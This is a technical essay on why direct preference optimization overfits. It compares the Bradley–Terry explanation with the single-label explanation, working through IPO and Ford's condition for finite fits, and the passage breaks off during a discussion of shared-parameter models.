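# Whether DPO overfitting comes from the Bradley–Terry model or from labeling each response pair once

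## How DPO turns preference labels into a reward gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with training on a fixed dataset using one loss function. Developers of open models still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, and rates the method as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

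The DPO loss often has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by strengthening the model's preference for one response in a pair over the other, far beyond the strength of people's actual preference. Researchers call this overfitting, and they disagree about whether the loss or the labels cause it.

### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one an annotator preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate or more concise of two.

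Annotators also disagree with one another, so each pair has a true preference probability, p\*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first response to the second. We can only estimate p\* from labels, each of which is a random draw that favors the first response with probability p\*. The observed preference frequency, p-hat, is the share of a pair's labels that favor the first response. With a thousand labels, p-hat would be close to p\*, but with only one, it is exactly 0 or 1. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), practical datasets can be expected to have one label per pair, or at most a few.

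How close p\* is to 0 or 1 depends on the pair. Rafailov and colleagues collected several human judgments on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Two people agreed 65% of the time when comparing a DPO summary with one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and 87% of the time when comparing a summary from that second model with one from a much noisier version of it. If every pair in a comparison had the same p\*, those rates would correspond to a p\* of about 0.77 and 0.93. Real pairs vary, but a p\* of 0.8 is not unusual.

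To train on such data one needs a rule that connects preferences to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, although *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) credits the original proposal to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a scalar reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that

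$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function σ is the link function, which turns a reward difference into a preference probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 1.39 gives 0.8. Only differences enter the formula, so adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Inverting the formula recovers the reward difference from the probability. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds log(p\*/(1 − p\*)) equal the true reward difference.

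For a single pair, this assumption rules out almost nothing. Any p\* strictly between 0 and 1 matches some finite difference, and only 0 and 1 need an infinite one. With three responses, the model is more restrictive, because the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.8. Bradley–Terry then requires them to prefer A to C with probability 0.94. A population that does so with probability 0.85 violates the model, even though its majority preferences still rank the responses A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that preferences with finite log-odds fit the model exactly when the log-odds add up in this way for every three responses.

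Standard RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. A second stage then trains the language model, or policy, π, by reinforcement learning on

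$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. This KL regularization is used because the reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones it was trained on. A policy that moves too far from the reference can produce poor responses that receive high rewards.

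### Removing the reward model

DPO rests on the fact that the second stage has a known solution. Divide the objective by −β, and it becomes a KL divergence between π and a particular target distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the target itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

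The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by the normalizer $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text, so the formula is of little direct use.

The change of variables gets around this. Solving for the reward gives

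$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of π\*, and write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Insert the result into the reward-model loss, and the DPO loss comes out:

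$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy. The difference between the two rewards is the reward gap, z = β × h, where h is the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss on a labeled pair is −log σ(z).

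Rafailov and colleagues show that this substitution loses no generality, since every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, up to a constant for each prompt. Unlike the RLHF objective, the DPO loss has no explicit penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β appears only as a multiplier inside σ. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even for preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, provided that the reward-model loss has a minimizer. This condition excludes cases where the best reward is infinite, which are the cases in dispute.

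### The optimum for a single pair

Take one pair in isolation: neither response occurs in any other pair, and the model is flexible enough to set the gap z freely. Let z be the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. A share p-hat of the labels favors the first response, and the rest favor the second. The average loss on the pair is

$$\ell(z) = -\,\hat p \,\log \sigma(z) - (1-\hat p)\,\log \sigma(-z).$$

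Its derivative is σ(z) − p-hat. Setting that to zero gives σ(z) = p-hat, or

$$z = \log \frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

The second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive, so for p-hat strictly between 0 and 1 this is the only minimum. At this minimum, the model's implied preference probability equals the observed frequency. The next table gives the optimal gap and the log-ratio difference h = z/β that the policy needs to produce it, for three of the β values that Rafailov and colleagues tried.

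| Observed frequency p-hat | Optimal gap z | h at β = 0.1 | h at β = 1 | h at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 4.60 | 0.92 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

β does not appear in the formula for z. It matters only in the conversion from z to h, and there it works as intended so long as z is finite: a large β means that a small shift away from the reference policy is enough. The shift can still be enormous. At β = 0.1, a pair with p-hat = 0.8 has its optimum where the odds of the first response against the second are about a million times what they were under the reference policy (4 to the tenth power). But that is a finite target, and raising β brings it closer. When p-hat = 1 there is no target to bring closer, because infinity divided by β is infinity. The rejected response's probability relative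 to the preferred one's must go to zero for every β.

When p-hat = 1, the loss approaches its minimum only as the gap z goes to infinity, so no finite training run reaches it. The gradient pushes the gap upward with strength σ(−z), which is 0.2 at a gap of 1.39, 0.01 at 4.6 and less than 0.00005 at 10, but never reverses direction. If plain gradient descent acted on z directly, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Fisch and colleagues similarly say that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches.

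The same calculation holds for the true probability p\*, which the observed frequency p-hat approaches as labels accumulate. Wills and colleagues give the optimum of the logistic loss with unlimited labels as log(p\*/(1 − p\*)), which is infinite when p\* is 1. So a gap can diverge because annotators are unanimous or because too few of them were asked. When pairs share responses, whether a finite optimum exists depends on the whole pattern of wins and losses, under a condition that dates back to Lester Ford in 1957.

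### Three things called overfitting

Writers on DPO use the word "overfitting" for at least three different events.

The reward gap derived above diverges because the loss on the training pairs keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. This divergence is the core of the dispute, and one can verify it mathematically without looking at the model's outputs.

Another is over-optimization, in which the real quality of outputs falls while the training objective still improves. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight late dip in DPO's performance and asked whether it was an instance of over-optimization. In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much larger dips. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results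 with the summaries in the dataset. With weak KL regularization, quality peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass, then declined as the model moved further from the reference policy. The decline began before any of the data had been repeated.

Overfitting can also mean that probability moves to responses absent from the data. This can happen because the DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not on the level of either. Suppose the reference policy gives both responses in a pair a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0001. At β = 1 the gap is now about 4.6, the optimum for p-hat = 0.99. But the preferred response has lost nine tenths of its probability, and about 19 percentage points have moved from the pair to responses that no annotator compared. Lambert shows a milder case in an actual DPO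 run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin between preferred and rejected responses widens while the log-probability of the preferred ones drifts down. Wills and colleagues therefore warn that a better ratio does not prove that the outputs are better.

A diverging reward gap, a shift of probability to unseen responses, and a decline in the model during training are separate events, and none entails the others. A model that gives a correct sum all of its probability and a wrong sum none has an infinite reward gap on that pair, and nothing is wrong with it. In the example with a gap of 4.6, probability shifts to unseen responses even though the optimum is finite. A model that gets worse after training on a quarter of its data still has finite gaps on every pair, so an infinite optimum can have harmed it only through the direction of the training updates. Divergence may well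 cause the other two events, but showing this requires evidence from training as well as a proof that the gap diverges.

Both main explanations for the divergence draw on work by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. The first is that the Bradley–Terry model causes it, because the model's link function turns a preference that is certain into an infinite reward difference, which no amount of KL regularization can offset. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a finite target gap instead. The second is that single labels cause it, because one label makes p-hat 0 or 1 whatever p\* is, and almost any objective that maximizes likelihood will then push the predicted probability to the same extreme. Their example of a pair with p\* = 0.8 and p-hat = 1 distinguishes the two explanations, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns that pair a true reward difference of 1.39, yet the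 DPO loss still has its optimum at infinity.

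## The case that the Bradley–Terry model is to blame

In their 2023 critique of DPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from the expectation that KL regularization with a large enough β will keep the trained policy near the reference policy, whatever the preference data look like. DPO does not do this when a preference is certain. Extra labels on such a pair would all agree with the existing ones, so the failure would persist even with unlimited data, which suggests that the cause is the objective rather than the dataset.

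### One objective with an adjustable function

The team compares methods by writing them as versions of a single objective. Let μ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from, such as an earlier version of the model. The prompt x is the same throughout, so the formulas omit it. For a non-decreasing function Ψ of a probability, the policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

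In words, draw a response from the policy and an opponent from μ, take the true probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response, and convert it into a score with Ψ. The policy should earn a high average score without moving far from the reference. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the average score in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{g(y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big].$$

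The function Ψ determines how much each preference counts. Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of p\* are the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. The objective is then the RLHF objective with the true reward, and DPO has the same optimum.

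When Bradley–Terry holds, DPO in effect maximizes the average log-odds of winning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object to how this scale values improvements near certainty. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.9933 adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. The log-odds also grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

### Preferences that are truly certain

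Suppose every annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, so that p\* = 1. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives $y_2$ zero probability at every β, just as it does for any pair with p-hat = 1. Too few labels cannot be the cause here, because p-hat equals p\*.

The effect of β also weakens as p\* approaches 1. Suppose a developer wants training to at most double the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$, relative to the reference policy. The smallest β that achieves this is 2 at p\* = 0.8, about 6.6 at p\* = 0.99, and about 13.3 at p\* = 0.9999. At p\* = 1, no finite β is large enough.

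Human annotators are seldom unanimous, but p\* really is 0 or 1 when the labels are deterministic. For example, a program that checks arithmetic will label the correct sum as preferred every time. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) fits DPO to deterministic synthetic choices and uses the logistic likelihood only as a fitting criterion, not as a model of noise in human choices.

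An infinite reward gap is harmless when the rejected response is a wrong sum, but annotators can also be unanimous when their preference is weak. Every annotator might prefer a summary to a copy of it with one misspelled word, and p\* would then be 1 even though the copy is nearly as good. A large β is meant to keep changes to the policy small, yet the policy would still stop producing the copy altogether. This example is the strongest support for the Bradley–Terry explanation, because no amount of data would help and the behavior plainly defeats the purpose of the KL penalty.

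### Deriving IPO

To fix this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with a bounded function, the identity Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. A response's score is then its average probability of winning against μ, written p\*(y ≻ μ). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two can differ by more than 1.

To train on this objective without reinforcement learning, they start from its solution, much as the derivation of DPO does. Let $h_\pi(y,y')$ be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Dividing the formula for π\*(y) by the one for π\*(y′) and taking logarithms gives

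$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}.$$

A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is optimal, so one can search for it by minimizing the average squared difference between the two sides over pairs drawn from μ. The team proves that this loss has a single minimum if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses.

The average win probabilities on the right are unknown, however. A dataset offers only a label I, equal to 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y′. The next step replaces the whole numerator with I. For an individual pair this looks wrong, because the expected label is p\*(y ≻ y′), which is generally not the difference between two average win probabilities. Over all pairs, though, the errors cancel. The reason is that $h_\pi(y,y')$ is itself a difference, u(y) − u(y′), where u is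 the log-ratio of one response. When the square is expanded, the policy and the target meet only in the product of h and the numerator. With either numerator, that product averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[u(y)\,\big(2p^*(y \succ \mu) - 1\big)\big],$$

since the average of p\*(y ≻ μ) over μ is one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant that the policy cannot affect.

Finally, each comparison enters the loss twice, once as ($y_w$, $y_l$) with label 1 and once as ($y_l$, $y_w$) with label 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of h, so the average of the two terms is

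$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β, so the target is 1/(2τ) in their notation. In terms of the reward gap z = βh, the target is one half for every labeled pair and every β. If the gap exceeds the target, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the gap. DPO's gradient never changes sign on a pair whose labels all agree.

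Their simplest example has two responses, a uniform reference policy, a uniform μ and p\* = 1. An opponent drawn from μ is $y_1$ half the time and $y_2$ half the time. Response $y_1$ ties with itself, which counts as one half, and always beats $y_2$, so its average win probability is 3/4. For $y_2$ it is 1/4. The IPO optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y_1) = \sigma\!\Big(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\Big).$$

IPO's probability for $y_1$ approaches the reference value of one half as β grows, and approaches 1 as β shrinks to zero. DPO's optimum is 1 for every β. In the same setup with other values of p\*, IPO gives $y_1$ a probability of σ((p\* − 0.5)/β). The next table shows the probability of $y_1$ at each method's optimum, given unlimited labels.

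| True preference probability p\* | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% | 51.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 71.5% | 62.0% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 52.5% |

The same β is a stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO because probabilities span a smaller range than log-odds, so comparing values within a column is more informative than comparing across columns. Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 1 cancels the regularization in DPO but has little effect in IPO. IPO is also not affected much when a dataset shows p-hat = 1 for a pair whose p\* is 0.8, since at β = 1 the error moves the optimum by about five percentage points. The drawback is that IPO barely distinguishes a pair on which annotators nearly agree from one on which they agree completely.

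### What the bandit experiments show

The team tested these predictions on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses and no text is involved. One problem had three responses, a, b and c, with a single label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. (Three such labels either rank the responses, as here, or form a cycle, which the team set aside.) The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers that a softmax function converted into probabilities. The team trained it with each loss at several values of β, using 18,000 steps of the Adam optimizer, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

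DPO moved all the probability to response a at every β. IPO kept the policy from becoming deterministic when β was large. The ten runs agreed so closely that the confidence intervals are hard to see in the plots.

Theory predicts both outcomes. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* extends its formula for DPO's optimum to datasets in which one response beats all the others and never loses, and in that case the response gets all the probability. IPO's three targets can't all be met, because if a leads b by 1/(2β) and b leads c by the same amount, then a leads c by twice the target. The least-squares solution has gaps of 1/(3β) between neighbors. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the three responses get about 45%, 32% and 23% of the probability.

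This experiment confirms that DPO diverges and that IPO does not, but it provides little evidence about the cause. Each pair has one label, and the team never specified p\*. Unanimous annotators would produce such a dataset, but annotators who disagree often would too. For example, the population described earlier fits Bradley–Terry exactly, with preference probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94. If each pair is labeled once, the three labels form some consistent ranking about 92% of the time, and DPO would then move all the probability to whichever response ranked first.

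In an appendix, the team did specify p\*, setting it to one half for every pair among 1,000 responses. Bradley–Terry is exactly true here, with equal rewards for all responses, and the ideal policy is the uniform reference. They then drew 1,000 random comparisons, so each response appeared in about two, and chance alone should leave roughly 230 responses with only wins and as many with only losses. DPO concentrated on a few of the winners and pushed some of the losers down to a probability of about $e^{-57}$. Both methods strayed far from the ideal policy when β was small, but raising β brought IPO close to it and had little effect on DPO. In a companion test with 100 responses, DPO did approach the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, although IPO needed far fewer. DPO therefore failed here even though the Bradley–Terry model was true, and more data fixed the problem.

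### The four-response table

Another bandit experiment was meant to show that the two methods can disagree about which response is best. The table below gives the probability that each row's response beats each column's response. The last two columns, added here, give the row total and the reward that a Bradley–Terry model assigns when fitted to evenly sampled pairs, with response 1's reward set to zero.

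| Response | vs. 1 | vs. 2 | vs. 3 | vs. 4 | Row total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.85 |

Response 1 usually beats response 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Response 4 beats each of the others three times out of four. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO favors response 4 while DPO favors response 1. They explain that response 1's 0.99 probability of beating response 2 skews the result toward response 1.

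DPO's exact optimum contradicts this explanation, although it sounds right because log-odds give lopsided wins so much weight. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition that the optimum must satisfy. When the pairs are sampled evenly, the fitted probabilities must have the same row totals as the true ones. In a Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so it also has a higher row total. The rewards must therefore rank the responses by row total, and response 4 comes first by a wide margin. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, DPO gives response 4 more than 99.9% of the probability, while IPO gives it about 78%.

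The claim would still fail if some responses were sampled more often than others, as long as both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their average win probability against the responses in the dataset, which voting theorists call the normalized Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the same theorem for reward models. IPO maximizes the same average win probability, subject to its KL penalty, so with a uniform reference policy both methods must give the highest probability to the same response.

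The team also reports that DPO failed to stay near the reference in this experiment as regularization became stronger. This too conflicts with the exact optimum. Every probability in the table lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the optimum is finite and raising β moves it toward the reference. Response 4's share falls to 50% at β = 1 and 29% at β = 5, compared with 25% under the reference. A small or unbalanced sample of comparisons, or unfinished training, might explain both reported results. The team did not release its code, so the cause is hard to trace. Whatever the cause, the experiment is poor evidence that the logistic link makes DPO choose the wrong response.

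### Which part of the method is at fault

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give more than one diagnosis. In their introduction, they blame the Bradley–Terry assumption that rewards for single responses can replace preferences between pairs. For the case p\* = 1, they add that the weakness is "even more pronounced" with finite data. When they introduce IPO, they attribute overfitting to "the unboundedness of Ψ, together with not training an explicit reward function".

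These are different claims, and their own experiments distinguish between them. DPO has a finite optimum on the four-response table, which badly violates the Bradley–Terry model, but diverges on the 1,000 equally good responses, which satisfy it perfectly. If DPO diverged because Bradley–Terry describes people badly, we would expect the opposite results.

The claim about Ψ is easier to defend because it applies whether a preference probability of 1 reflects the annotators' actual preferences or results from having only one label. The claim concerns a single property of the link function, that it reaches 1 only at infinity, and does not depend on whether rewards can summarize human preferences. It is conditional, however, because an unbounded Ψ causes harm only when its input is 0 or 1.

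The other half of that last diagnosis is that DPO has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is protected by underfitting its reward model, even though it fits that model with the same logistic loss on the same labels. When every p-hat is 0 or 1, the optimal rewards are infinite, but reward models in practice never reach them, partly because developers regularize them. The reinforcement learning stage then weighs finite rewards against the KL penalty, so β still limits how far the policy moves. If a reward model gives a difference of 3 on a pair, for example, the optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds by 20 at β = 1, but by only 1.8 at β = 5. DPO lacks this protection because its implicit reward is computed from the policy, so fitting the labels more closely means moving the policy further. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024),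 who include several of the same researchers, emphasize this point in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They argue that removing the learned reward removes an important source of regularization, and that DPO may then converge to deterministic choices.

This is plausible, but it concerns how far training goes, and both methods have the same optimum. A DPO run that stopped at a reward gap of 3 would change the odds on that pair by the same factors, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit DPO's overfitting. Their argument needs evidence that reward models typically stop at smaller gaps than DPO policies do, but they offer no measurements, and their bandit experiments include no reward model. The argument also weakens the case against Bradley–Terry. If RLHF can combine that model with 0-or-1 labels and still produce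 a well-regularized policy, the model alone is not enough to cause the problem in practice.

Later work mostly repeats the diagnosis in its shortest form. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting because it relies on neither reward modeling nor the Bradley–Terry assumption. *BPO* (2025) attributes the overfitting to DPO's use of Bradley–Terry when "observed preferences are deterministic", which covers both unanimous annotators and single labels. Chen and colleagues likewise describe IPO as a response to overfitting in methods that rely on parametric models such as Bradley–Terry. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) comes closer to the mechanism by explaining that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term, whereas the preferences that IPO optimizes are bounded.

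Papers define Ψ differently, which makes the claim about its boundedness easy to misread. In the original objective, Ψ is a score for a preference probability, and IPO works because its score is bounded. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism of the Bradley–Terry approximation but defines Ψ as a loss on the reward gap z, equal to −log σ(z) for DPO and (z − 1)² for IPO. This IPO loss grows without limit as the gap becomes large in either direction, and its growth at large positive gaps keeps the optimum finite.

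## The case that single labels are to blame

The finite-sample explanation is strongest for the pair with p\* = 0.8 and only one label. Bradley–Terry can describe the annotators' preferences exactly with a modest reward difference, but the gap still diverges because one label is too little data to estimate a probability.

One time in five, the label favors the response that most annotators would reject, and training then pushes the gap without limit in the wrong direction. This doesn't happen when all annotators would prefer the same response, because any label on the pair then matches the population's preference.

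Extra labels on each pair help, but slowly. The gap on an isolated pair diverges whenever all its labels agree, and n independent labels all agree with probability $(p^*)^n + (1-p^*)^n$. The last column gives the probability that they all favor the less popular response.

| Labels per pair | Unanimous, p\* = 0.5 | Unanimous, p\* = 0.8 | Unanimous, p\* = 0.99 | Unanimously wrong, p\* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
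| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.0000001 |

At p\* = 0.8, three labels per pair almost eliminate divergence in the wrong direction but still leave about half the pairs with an infinite optimum. In a dataset of 10,000 such pairs, ten labels each would require 100,000 judgments and still leave about 1,070 divergent pairs. Bringing the expected number of divergent pairs below one would take 42 labels per pair. At p\* = 0.99, even ten labels usually agree, so a developer could not tell from the data whether a preference was certain or nearly certain.

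### When a Bradley–Terry fit is finite

These figures treat each pair in isolation, but pairs that share responses constrain one another. Ford's 1957 condition covers these pairs too. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it with sports teams. Every team has a finite estimated strength if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. For preference data, finite estimates require that however the responses to a prompt are split into two groups, each group wins at least once against the other.

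To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no response in group A ever lost to one in group B. Adding the same amount t to the reward of every response in A leaves the reward gaps within each group unchanged. In every comparison between the groups, it increases the winner's reward minus the loser's by t. The loss therefore keeps falling as t grows, however large t gets.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Suppose also that the rewards keep moving in a fixed direction that doesn't just add the same constant to all of them. The responses whose rewards rise fastest form one group, and at least one of them lost a comparison to a response outside it. The reward gap on that comparison moves ever further against its label, so its loss grows without limit. The total loss therefore eventually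 rises in every such direction. Since it is also convex, it has a minimum at finite rewards, and these are unique up to a constant added to all of them.

Another way to check the condition is to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A unique finite fit exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from every item to every other, according to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). Linking all the items through comparisons is not enough. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the example of an item that has beaten all the others, whose score is infinite. If no comparison links two groups, the loss neither pushes them apart nor determines the difference between their scores.

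A prompt fails the condition whenever one of its responses appears in only one comparison with one label, since that response has either no win or no loss. Preference data usually gives each prompt one preferred response and one rejected response. Every prompt in that format fails, because the rejected response has no win.

Ford's condition for finite estimates depends only on which items beat which. It does not involve p\*, and it can fail whether or not the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators well. So although Butler and Whelan call infinite estimates a drawback of the model, their remark does not necessarily support the similar-sounding explanation that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues favor.

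### Single labels that do not cause divergence

Single labels do not guarantee divergence, however. Suppose response a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a, with one label per pair. Every p-hat is 0 or 1, as in any dataset of single labels. Yet the condition holds, because any split separates one response from the other two, and that response beat one of them and lost to the other.

The optimum is easy to find. The three gaps, each measured in the direction of its label, must add up to zero:

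$$(r_a - r_b) + (r_b - r_c) + (r_c - r_a) = 0.$$

The loss −log σ(z) is convex, so for a fixed sum of gaps the total loss is smallest when the gaps are equal, which here means all three are zero. At DPO's optimum, the three responses have equal rewards, the predicted preference probability is one half for every pair, and the responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left this kind of dataset out of their three-response experiment, in which DPO always diverged.

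Cycles are uncommon when the responses differ clearly in quality and more common when they are similar. Larger sets of responses also have more ways to meet the condition for a finite fit. If every pair in a set of equally good responses gets one label, the probability of a finite fit is 25% for three responses, 37.5% for four, 53% for five and about 96% for ten. So a dataset with one label per pair can still give a finite fit if each response is compared with enough others. Under this analysis, the fit to a preference dataset usually diverges because the dataset combines single labels with responses that appear in only one pair.

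Inconsistent labels keep the fit from diverging, but they don't supply the missing information, so the fit can still be bad. In the earlier population with preference probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94, the true rewards of the best and worst responses differ by 2.77, but their fitted rewards are equal whenever the labels form a cycle.

Finite and infinite gaps can also occur in the same dataset. If a fourth response, d, loses once to a and appears in no other comparison, the gaps among a, b and c stay at zero, while d falls infinitely far behind all three. Butler and Whelan classify such cases with terms from logistic regression. Under complete separation, some set of rewards agrees with every label, and every labeled gap diverges. Under overlap, which includes the cycle without d, every gap is finite. The dataset with d has quasi-complete separation, in which some gaps diverge and others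 do not.

### Models with shared parameters

All of this assumes that each response has its own freely adjustable reward. A language model computes every response's probability from the same parameters, so a label on one pair can change the gap on another. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, work out a simple version in which training changes only the model's last layer. Let φ(x, y) be the vector of features that the frozen layers compute for a response, and let θ be the trainable weights. With a uniform reference policy, the gap on a labeled pair is

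$$z = \beta\,\theta \cdot \big(\varphi(x,y_w) - \varphi(x,y_l)\big).$$

DPO is then logistic regression on feature differences. The data are separable if some θ makes every gap positive. Doubling that θ doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite θ is optimal.

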